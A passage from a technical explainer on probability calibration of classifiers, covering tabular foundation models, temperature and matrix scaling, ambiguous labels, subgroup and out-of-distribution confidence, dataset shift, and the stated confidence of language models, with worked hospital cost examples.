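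With 3,000 patients, the advantage disappeared. At a rate of 10%, the average distance between predicted and true risk was 0.006 to 0.009 for logistic regression and about 0.007 for TabPFN-3.5. But results still varied between training samples. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within 0.01 of the truth and its slope and intercept were each within 0.1 of their ideal values. Only about three quarters of the logistic regressions trained on 3,000 patients met this standard.

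Ebrahim also drew 1,000 simulation designs at random, with 4 to 30 features and 150 to 4,000 patients. The foundation models' predicted risks were closer to the truth by more than 0.01 in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly those with few patients and many features, where theory predicts the most overconfidence from logistic regression. They were not worse by that much in any design.

TabICLv2 was an exception with large samples because it divides its logits by 0.9, which makes them 11% larger. Its calibration slope settled near 0.9 as the data grew. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1, with 3,000 patients and an outcome rate of 10%, the slope moved close to 1 and the share of samples that met the standard for weak calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

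Ebrahim's results on real patients are exploratory but broadly similar. With 200 training patients from a stroke trial, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error for predicting death within 14 days was 0.024 lower than logistic regression's (95% interval 0.020 to 0.029). With 3,000 patients, the difference was 0.0005. In another trial, CRASH-2, every model was still overconfident with 3,000 patients, and median calibration slopes were between 0.70 and 0.85.

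*TabTune* (2025) also reports that TabPFN is well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05, while tree ensembles often have an ECE above 0.08. This comparison does not apply to linear models.

### Classifiers on frozen network features

A common compromise is to take features from a pretrained network and train only a small classifier on them. Zhang and colleagues compared nine such classifiers on 14 datasets of images, text and audio, using 11 pretrained networks. They ran 22,820 comparisons with 5 to 1,000 training examples per class and ranked the classifiers in each one. The table gives the average ranks of four of the classifiers, where 1 is best.

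| Classifier | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Logistic regression | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Two-layer neural network | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

Logistic regression did better than the two-layer network on all three measures, which is the clearest evidence here for the reputation of linear models. But the advantage wasn't consistent, since both models' ranks had a standard deviation of about two places between comparisons, many of which shared the same data. Ranks also don't show how large the errors were or whether the models were overconfident. Li and Sur's linear models, trained on pretrained features with at most about two examples per feature, were poorly calibrated.

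ECE alone can mislead. The nearest-neighbour classifier ranks slightly ahead of logistic regression on ECE but far behind on cross-entropy. It uses only five neighbours and gives zero probability to any class that isn't among them, which cross-entropy penalises heavily when that class is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the pretrained networks themselves, and one of them was very underconfident. With 50 recordings of each spoken digit, a fully retrained audio network was right 98.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.79. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.013 of that, so the network's mean confidence must have been only about 0.2. They stopped training when validation accuracy stopped improving, and by then the network had learned to pick the right digit but its logits were still small.

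### Conditions that predict the direction of the error

The conditions in the table are better predictors of overconfidence than whether a model is linear or a neural network, which isn't enough on its own.

| Condition | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples for each pattern the model can fit, and long training | Overconfidence | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, logistic regression on Hill-Valley |
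| Training stops before the logits have grown | Underconfidence | Retrained audio network |
| Training methods that discourage high confidence, with plenty of data | Underconfidence | ConvNeXt on ImageNet |
| Plenty of data, but a model of the wrong form | Either, depending on the input | Logistic regression on classes with different spreads |
| New data harder than the training data | A shift towards overconfidence | Older models on ImageNet-V2 |

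The third condition is the least certain, because nobody has isolated the cause of ConvNeXt's underconfidence. The conditions can also work against each other. A large network retrained on 500 images could be overconfident because it has so few examples or underconfident because training stopped early. Its training error may be near zero in both cases, so its confidence on the training images is more informative. If that confidence is close to 1 but the network makes many errors on held-out images, overconfidence is likely. If that confidence is low even though nearly every training answer is correct, the logits are probably too small.

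## Can the overconfidence be corrected after training?

A model that is overconfident at every level of confidence usually has logits that are too large, and shrinking them doesn't require retraining. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number. Other corrections can fix errors that aren't a matter of scale, but they fit more parameters to held-out data and can overfit it.

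### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for calibration in 2017. It takes four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled examples, known as the calibration set, and don't train on them.
2. Run the trained network on these examples and save the logits. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, for which softmax(z/T) has the lowest average cross-entropy on the calibration set.
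4. For every new input, divide the logits by T before applying softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, because every logit is divided by the same positive number. With more than two classes, though, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. At T = 1, an input with logits of 1, 0 and −10 gets a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits of 1.74, 0 and 0 gets 0.74. At T = 2, the first input has the higher confidence, 0.62 compared with 0.54.

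The third step uses the same loss that made the network overconfident, but on held-out examples. There, wrong answers stop the loss from falling as the logits grow. In the earlier table of margins, the test loss was lowest at a margin of 2.2, so a model with margins of 8 would get a temperature of about 3.6.

If the invented neural network behaves on a calibration set exactly as it did on its 1,000 test inputs, the cross-entropy is lowest at T = 2.54. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.60. Dividing that by 2.54 gives a logit of 1.81, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.86.

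| Original confidence | Corrected confidence | Accuracy | Corrected confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The ECE falls from 0.135 to 0.003 and the cross-entropy from 0.67 to 0.46, below the linear model's 0.52. The network is now about as well calibrated as the linear model and still more accurate. But the correction doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong, because the 112 errors are still among the same 800 predictions, all of which now have a confidence of 0.86. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject every prediction.

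Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose T so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set, instead of minimizing cross-entropy. For the invented network, this gives T = 2.56. They tried both rules on eight image networks and got similar temperatures and ECEs. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, minimizing cross-entropy gave a temperature of 2.14 and reduced ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, while their rule gave 2.28 and reduced it to 4.8%.

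### Corrections with more fitted numbers

Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, multiplies the logit by a slope and adds a shift, so the corrected probability is σ(az + b). Vector scaling extends this to more classes by giving each class its own slope and shift. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a shift.

Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. Isotonic regression, described earlier as a way of drawing reliability diagrams, does the same but determines the bins from the data. With many classes, both methods usually treat each class separately and then rescale the results to sum to one.

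The table shows how many parameters each method fits for a 100-class problem. It also gives the ECE that Guo and colleagues measured for their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 after fitting each correction on 5,000 held-out images.

| Correction | Fitted numbers, 100 classes | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% |
| Histogram binning | 1,500 with 15 bins per class | 2.66% |
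| Isotonic regression | depends on the data | 4.99% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% |

Matrix scaling made the network's calibration worse. It is a softmax regression with the 100 logits as its features, and here it fitted about two parameters per held-out image. A linear model with so little data overfits, whether its features are pixels or another model's logits. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling fits only 110 parameters, and with as many held-out images as before, it lowered the ResNet's ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%. The difference between 1.26% and 1.32% is too small to be meaningful with 10,000 test images.

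Guo and colleagues concluded that simple models correct calibration best. Later work suggests that more flexible models did worse more because they lacked a suitable penalty than because they had too many parameters. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) apply temperature scaling and then fit a matrix with penalties that are stronger when there are more classes and weaker when there are more calibration examples. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered the test cross-entropy by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling alone, while matrix scaling without the penalties raised it by 35. The matrix helped LeNet more, lowering its loss by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling alone, so LeNet's errors weren't mainly in the scale of its logits.

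*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested dozens of corrections on nearly 1,800 combinations of dataset and model. It ranked the methods by squared error on test data. A correction that uses only the model's probabilities can't improve how well they separate the classes, so any fall in squared error must come from better calibration. Each method's win rate is the share of competing methods it beats, averaged over the experiments. Leaving the model uncorrected counts as one of the methods.

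For image classifiers with several classes, the uncorrected model had a win rate below 0.2, compared with almost 0.95 for structured matrix scaling. For classical models on two-class tabular data, the uncorrected model's win rate was about 0.5, and no correction did much better than 0.6. Binning methods often did worse there than no correction, even though they did well on ECE. Binning assigns one probability to predictions that were usefully different, and ECE doesn't penalize this. So correction is worthwhile for most image networks, but a model trained on tabular data may not need it.

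CalArena also shows that it matters where a correction is applied. Platt scaling was among the best methods for two classes when applied to the logits, but it made the classical tabular models worse when applied directly to the probabilities, as in scikit-learn.

### The calibration slope of a logistic regression

Dividing the logit of a logistic regression by T is the same as dividing all its weights and its bias by T. Statisticians call this shrinking the coefficients. To find out how much shrinkage a model needs, they fit a second logistic regression on new data, with the model's logit z as its only feature:

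logit of P(Y = 1) = a + b × z.

Here b is the calibration slope, which Ebrahim used to measure overconfidence in the clinical simulations, and a is the intercept. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the intercept is zero, the right temperature is 1/b, so a slope of 0.5 gives T = 2. Platt scaling fits a and b and uses them to correct the predictions.

Logistic regression can need as much correction as a neural network. In the simulation by Sur and Candès with five examples per feature, the calibration slope is about 0.38. A temperature of 2.6 turns predictions of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 into 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, all within about 0.01 of the true rates. With ten examples per feature, the temperature would be about 1.5. Temperature scaling removes nearly all of the overconfidence in both cases, but it can't correct errors in the direction of the weights, so the model stays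 less accurate than one with the true weights.

Shrinking the logits isn't enough on its own when one class is rare. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for most patients, and 5% is right on average. Dividing its logits by 1.5 raises that prediction to 12%. The intercept prevents this by shifting all the logits back down, but the shift can also change the predicted class for inputs whose predicted probability is close to one half.

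The slope and intercept can also be used to test whether a model needs correcting. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) fits a slope and intercept for every class except a reference class, then compares twice the resulting fall in total cross-entropy with the value expected by chance. For two classes, a result above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. On the 1,000 invented predictions, the result is more than 400 for the network and about 0.8 for the linear model, so only the network clearly needs correction. The test can miss errors that a slope and intercept can't describe, such as the steps in the example with two uniform classes.

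Temperature scaling can be used even when only probabilities are available, contrary to another claim by Vennos and colleagues. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which softmax ignores, so dividing either by T gives the same answer. In practice, software has to replace probabilities of exactly zero with a small positive number, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

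### When one temperature can't separate easy and hard inputs

Temperature scaling always gives two inputs with the same logits the same confidence. This is a problem when a network is nearly certain around all its training points and the classes overlap. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes on a line, a network with the same large logits everywhere is right 75% of the time at best.

The best temperature for this network sets every confidence to 0.75. Confidence then equals accuracy and the ECE is zero, but every probability is wrong by 0.25, because the true value is either 0.5 or 1. The cross-entropy is 0.56, while the lowest possible value is 0.35. Training removed the difference between easy and hard inputs from the logits, so no function of those logits can restore it.

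An earlier version of Chidambaram and Ge's paper on temperature scaling, *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration* (2023), proves that a different training method, Mixup, can avoid this problem. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, such as 70% of one image and 30% of another, with the labels blended in the same proportions. In their experiments with image networks, Mixup removed the regions of near-certainty around training points. Their theorem on the limits of temperature scaling is about distance from the true probabilities, a stricter standard than ECE, so it doesn't imply that temperature scaling leaves a high ECE on ordinary datasets.

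### Labels that hide disagreement

The labels in the calibration set can also be unsuitable for fitting a temperature. When annotators disagree about an image, datasets usually keep only the majority label. Fitting a temperature to these labels treats a 70 to 30 split among annotators as if everyone had agreed.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a simulation with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another. A network trained on majority labels was underconfident relative to those labels, so temperature scaling gave T = 0.62 and raised its confidence. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

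They found a similar error on real photographs, using CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They measured the ECE of a ResNet-50 against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

| Labels used to fit T | Temperature | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 4.97% |
| Majority vote | 2.03 | 4.29% |
| One random annotator per image | about 3.17 | 1.53% |
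| All annotators | 3.18 | 1.51% |

One label per image worked as well as 51, as long as it came from one person rather than a vote. Fitting to disagreement between labellers therefore doesn't require collecting more labels.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to single labels and to full label distributions for nine combinations of model and dataset. Fitting to the distributions gave a lower squared error in all nine, by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for language tasks in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern. However, Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples and with different losses, so the labels may not account for all of the difference. Tao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used the same calibration images for both.

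The right labels depend on what the confidence is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict whether a lesion is malignant, and a biopsy will settle that, the biopsy result is a better label than the opinions of several dermatologists. For predicting how likely another dermatologist is to agree, dermatologists' individual opinions are the right labels and the majority vote is misleading.

### Small or unrepresentative calibration sets

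A correction fitted to few examples adds noise, which matters most when there is little error to remove. The invented linear model is overconfident by only 0.01. With 200 calibration examples, sampling noise would typically shift a corrected confidence near 0.85 by about 0.03, so temperature scaling would probably make the model's calibration worse. Even with 1,000 examples, the typical error would be about 0.015, which is still larger than the original overconfidence. For the network, 200 examples would give an error of about 0.03 in the top bin, which is small compared with the gap of 0.13 that the correction removes.

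*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) reports this kind of harm in real data. Cavus applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and three-parameter beta calibration to up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets. Correction helped on the datasets where the models were clearly miscalibrated. Among the datasets where the models were already well calibrated, the two smallest had calibration sets of 200 and 264 cases. On those two, correction increased ECE and made equally accurate models disagree more often about the same applicants. Cavus attributes this to overfitting, especially by isotonic regression. The test sets were as small as the calibration sets, so the ECE values are noisy, but the increase agrees in direction with the calculation for the linear model.

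A correction with more parameters to fit needs more data. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, varied the size of the calibration set and found that temperature scaling reached a low ECE with few examples, while histogram binning needed more. When labelled data are scarce, cross-validation avoids reserving examples for calibration alone. The TabRepo predictions that Berta and colleagues used to test structured matrix scaling were made this way, with eight models each trained on seven eighths of the data and used to predict the remaining eighth. Every example can then help fit the correction, because its prediction comes from a model that wasn't trained on it.

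Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration data and later inputs come from the same distribution. If they don't, adding more calibration examples won't help. For example, a temperature T that a hospital fits on images from one scanner may be wrong for images from another.

### Training for accuracy first and calibrating second

Developers can also limit overconfidence during training, for example with label smoothing or a penalty on large logits. But a model that is better calibrated before correction isn't always better calibrated afterward. Wang and colleagues trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and with three methods that discourage high confidence, then applied temperature scaling to all of them. One of the three, focal loss, gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-10 and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of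 online posts in 20 categories.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | 20 Newsgroups, before | 20 Newsgroups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.43% | 0.95% | 20.82% | 3.11% |
| Label smoothing | 2.72% | 2.54% | 5.85% | 5.22% |
| Penalty on logits | 2.93% | 2.71% | 13.31% | 2.71% |
| Focal loss | 3.00% | 1.39% | 3.82% | 3.77% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave the worst calibration before temperature scaling and the best after it. Wang and colleagues explain that the three methods bring average confidence down to average accuracy but lose information about which inputs are hard. The best temperature for the label-smoothed network was 0.96, so rescaling its logits couldn't fix the remaining error. Histogram binning, which can correct errors that differ between confidence levels, brought the two networks' calibration errors much closer together, to 0.74%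 with ordinary training and 0.94% with label smoothing.

The pattern has exceptions. After temperature scaling, the penalty on logits gave the lowest ECE on 20 Newsgroups, and label smoothing (1.37%) was nearly equal to ordinary training (1.35%) on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of each method by its ECE before scaling, and a different strength might have given a lower ECE after it.

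Berta and colleagues used correction after training to choose when to stop training. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation data and record the validation loss with that temperature applied. They keep the epoch where this loss is lowest, even if the network is badly overconfident at that point, and then apply its temperature. Across several kinds of model and data, this gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest uncorrected validation loss.

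The same rule can set the strength of weight decay or label smoothing. A developer can compare settings by their loss after temperature scaling, so that no setting is rejected just because its logits are the wrong size. A penalty is worth keeping if it still lowers that loss.

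## When can a classifier's confidence be relied on?

Whether a calibration error matters depends on what people do with the confidence. Suppose a hospital can act automatically on a model's prediction or pay for a human review. A wrong automatic action costs 10, a correct one costs nothing, and a review costs 0.5 and always finds the right answer. If a prediction is correct with probability p, acting on it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 0.95. If the model is calibrated, the hospital should therefore act on predictions with more than 95% confidence and review the rest.

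The invented neural network makes 800 of its 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.99, so all 800 pass this threshold.

| What the hospital does with the 800 predictions | Wrong actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, if 99% are correct as the confidence implies | 8 | 80 |
| Acts, with the actual accuracy of 86% | 112 | 1,120 |
| Reviews them all | 0 | 400 |

The hospital expects acting on these predictions to cost 320 less than reviewing them, but it actually costs 720 more. Temperature scaling would prevent this loss by lowering their confidence to 0.86, which would lead the hospital to review them all.

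A calibration error changes the decision only if it moves the confidence across the threshold. The network's largest gap is in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where it is overconfident by 0.20, but the hospital loses nothing because it reviews those predictions anyway. A much smaller gap can raise costs if it crosses the threshold. If predictions at 0.96 are right 93% of the time, each automatic action costs 0.70 on average, while a review would cost 0.50. The threshold also depends on the cost of a wrong action. If that cost were only 2, the threshold would be 0.75, and the hospital would act automatically on predictions in the 0.8 to 0.9 bin that it should review.

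### Ranking and probability

A hospital with enough staff to review 200 predictions in every 1,000 can use confidence as a ranking and review the 200 least confident. This only requires wrong predictions to have lower confidence than right ones, so the confidence values don't have to be probabilities.

The usual measure of a ranking is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help to find errors, and 1 means it separates correct predictions from wrong ones perfectly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses ROC-AUC for ranking, ECE for calibration and squared error for the two together. The table gives ROC-AUC and ECE for the invented models, treating predictions in the same bin as tied.

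| Model | ROC-AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| Network | 0.63 | 0.135 |
| Network after temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.003 |

Temperature scaling nearly removes the network's calibration error but doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. With two classes and a logit z for class 1, the confidence is σ(|z|) before scaling and σ(|z|/T) after it, and both increase with |z|. The same 200 predictions are therefore the least confident before and after scaling, and they contain 78 of the network's 190 errors. A random 200 would contain about 38. With more than two classes, scaling can reorder some inputs, as in the earlier example with three logits.

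Even after recalibration, the network is worse than the linear model at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the extreme case, a model that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

An overconfident model can still support the decision, without any change to its probabilities, if its more confident predictions are more often right. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time at confidence 0.999 and 90% of the time at 0.99. It is overconfident at both levels, but the hospital can measure these error rates on held-out data and act only above 0.995. No such cutoff exists for the invented network, because its 800 most confident predictions all have the same confidence.

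### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its average accuracy on all inputs given that confidence, and the average can hide large differences between groups of inputs. Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 0.97 confidence on images from two scanners. About 970 will be correct, but if one scanner supplied only a few of the images, accuracy on those could be far below 97%.

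| Scanner | Predictions | Accuracy | Cost of acting | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.99 | 90 | 450 |
| B | 100 | 0.79 | 210 | 50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.97 | 300 | 500 |

The hospital would do better to act on the predictions for scanner A's images and review those for scanner B's, at a cost of 140, than to act on all 1,000 predictions, at a cost of 300. If it looked only at the combined figures, it would choose the second option. Patients scanned on scanner B also bear 21 of the 30 errors, although they make up a tenth of the total.

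*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in lending. A lender could assign every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away the members who were likely to repay.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' remedy, multicalibration, requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, but a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, must be able to identify each one from the input data, because requiring calibration in every possible group would amount to requiring perfect predictions. They proved that we can adjust any predictor to meet their requirement without making it less accurate, as measured by squared distance from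 the true probabilities.

Confidence is hard to calibrate within small groups. A simple bound on the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. There is a better bound, but a rare group still needs enough examples of its own. Calibrating by group is nevertheless practical at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that doesn't need a list of groups in advance and is now part of hundreds of production models at Meta.

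Averages also hide differences between classes in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, aimed for 90% on ImageNet with a 152-layer ResNet. Three versions of the method came within 0.1 percentage points of the target overall, but in the 5% of classes with the largest deviations, they were off by an average of 16 to 23 points. Some of this is noise, because with only about 40 test images per class, the most extreme 5% would be off by about 11 points even if the true rate were 90% in every class.

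### Inputs far from the training data

Calibration is measured on test data that resemble the training data. This measurement doesn't show whether a model's confidence is reliable on inputs unlike those in the test set, where it can be close to 1 without justification.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network that replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. This divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

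Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward in a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line can't keep leaving and re-entering them, so from some distance onward it stays in a single region. In that region, let v_k be the weights for class k and a_k its constant. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l).

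If no two classes have identical weights in the region, then for almost every x, one class has a larger v·x than all the others. Its lead grows in proportion to α, so its confidence approaches 1.

Only the last step of this argument is needed for a linear model, because it has one region. Its logit at αx is αw·x + b, which grows in magnitude without limit in every direction except those where w·x is exactly zero. If w·x is 2 and the bias is zero, the confidence is 0.88 at x and 0.99995 at 5x. A single feature in the wrong units can have the same effect. If a clerk enters a patient's height in millimetres instead of centimetres, that feature's contribution to the logit becomes ten times as large.

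High confidence far from the training data can be correct. When each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread, the true logit is a straight line, and the class of a distant input is nearly certain. But the training data can't show whether the line continues beyond that data.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because the scaled logits still grow without limit. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence scores are among the highest.

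Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixel values have fixed limits. But when they brought the scaled images back within those limits, the networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% of them.

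They then trained the networks on noise images as well, with a penalty for confident predictions on those images. The table gives the mean confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

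The extra training lowered confidence about noise to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, without raising test error. But it had no effect on confidence about CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images. In practice, images like these are a more likely source of mistakes than noise.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Another remedy deals with the cause more directly. A model extrapolates with the weights it has learned, although the data leave those weights uncertain, and the uncertainty has more effect as the features grow. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the weights of the last layer with a normal distribution and average the predictions over it. For two classes, this approximately replaces the logit μ·φ with

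z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ),

where φ is the list of features entering the last layer, μ the mean of the weights and Σ their covariance. Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to φ, so z levels off instead of growing without limit.

With a single feature, the limit on confidence depends on the ratio of the weight to its standard deviation. If the two are equal, confidence levels off at about 0.83. If the weight is twice its standard deviation, confidence levels off at about 0.96, which is high enough for the hospital to act. The method therefore keeps confidence below 1 but doesn't guarantee that it falls below a useful threshold.

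The method doesn't require retraining because it uses the trained weights as the mean and estimates the covariance from the curvature of the training loss. Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on pairs of easily confused classes, using noise images multiplied by 100 as the distant inputs.

| Training data (two classes) | Noise: original | Noise: temperature scaling | Noise: Bayesian last layer | Test images: original | Test images: Bayesian last layer |
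|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 68% | 99.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 98% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| House numbers | 99% | 96% | 51% | 99% | 81% |

Mean confidence about noise fell to close to 50% in two of the three cases, but confidence about ordinary test images also fell by about 20 points. At a threshold of 95%, many more of those images would need review. The test was also favourable, because Kristiadi and colleagues had used noise images to set the width of the distribution. The theorem covers only two classes. With all ten handwritten digits, the last-layer method left confidence about noise at 99.9%. A version that treats every layer's weights as uncertain lowered it to 56%, but took much longer to make predictions.

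Other ways of estimating uncertainty can also fail on inputs far outside the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues tested four neural methods that give an uncertainty alongside each probability, including an ensemble of networks. On these inputs, the uncertainty was close to zero in nearly every case. Two methods that don't use neural networks did better, though one also behaved oddly in places. Such distant inputs barely affect ECE, because a normal test set contains few of them.

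### Changes in the data after deployment

Less extreme changes are more common. In the scanner example, suppose the hospital buys more B scanners and their share of the predictions made with 0.97 confidence rises from 10% to 50%. Accuracy at that confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.89, although the model and both types of scanner are unchanged. If the model had been calibrated for each scanner separately, it would have stayed calibrated under the new mix.

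Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for any given input stay the same. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a correction that reduced calibration error on simulated data under several definitions of calibration.

A change in how common a class is can harm calibration even more. Suppose a model is calibrated where 10% of patients have a disease, and a clinic uses it where only 1% do. If ill patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, the odds of disease for a patient with the same features are 11 times lower. A prediction of 0.95 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.63. The clinic can correct this by subtracting 2.4 from each patient's logit, but only if it knows the new rate.

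Real changes usually combine several of these effects. An early large comparison of methods under such changes was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). Many later studies relied on artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used natural changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, and three results bear on what a user should do:

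- Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated on the changed data than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction followed.
- Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration further. It worked best on changed data when each network had its own temperature before averaging.
- For a single network, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set helped on changed data, even for medical scans. About one texture picture for every ten calibration images was enough.

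The third result probably arises because the extra pictures simply lower the network's confidence overall, which suits harder data. This would also explain why, on several of the tasks, the same step made calibration worse on data like the original training set. It often made averaged networks worse as well.

A correction fitted to the original data can make calibration worse if the data changes a lot. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer underconfident models, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption. Temperature scaling removed EVA's underconfidence, which had partly offset the fall in accuracy on corrupted images.

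### What language models say about their confidence

A language model's softmax output gives a probability for each possible next token. When a user asks how sure the model is and it answers "90%", that number is part of the generated text. Findings about the calibration of softmax outputs don't automatically apply to this stated confidence. Stated confidence is often the only measure users can get because, as Matsnev notes, most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

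*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence and accuracy of 11 models on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where they got 59% right, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

One of the six sets varied the difficulty of a single task. Given a person's sex and current age, the models predicted the age at which the person would die and estimated the probability that the prediction was correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true probability, so the comparison has no sampling noise from a test set.

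| Guess must be within | Stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

The true probability rose by 82 points from the hard version to the easy one, but the models' stated confidence rose by only 46. The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, so a single correction fitted to a mixture of hard and easy questions would be wrong for both.

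The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The other six also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, which makes it hard to apply a threshold such as 97%. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

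Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for three of the models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly worse calibrated. But the models had written out their reasoning first, and once a model has written that the answer is C, it will give the token "C" a high probability whether or not C is correct.

A single confidence figure also combines different kinds of uncertainty. An agent shopping for a user online may be unsure because many products are similar, or because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size. Human review might help in the first case, but in the second the agent should ask the user. Matsnev had models report the two kinds of uncertainty separately and ask a question when the request seemed incomplete. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked necessary details, this improved the F1 score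 for asking by 73% over a single confidence figure, averaged over five models. F1 is high only if the agent asks when it needs to and rarely asks otherwise.
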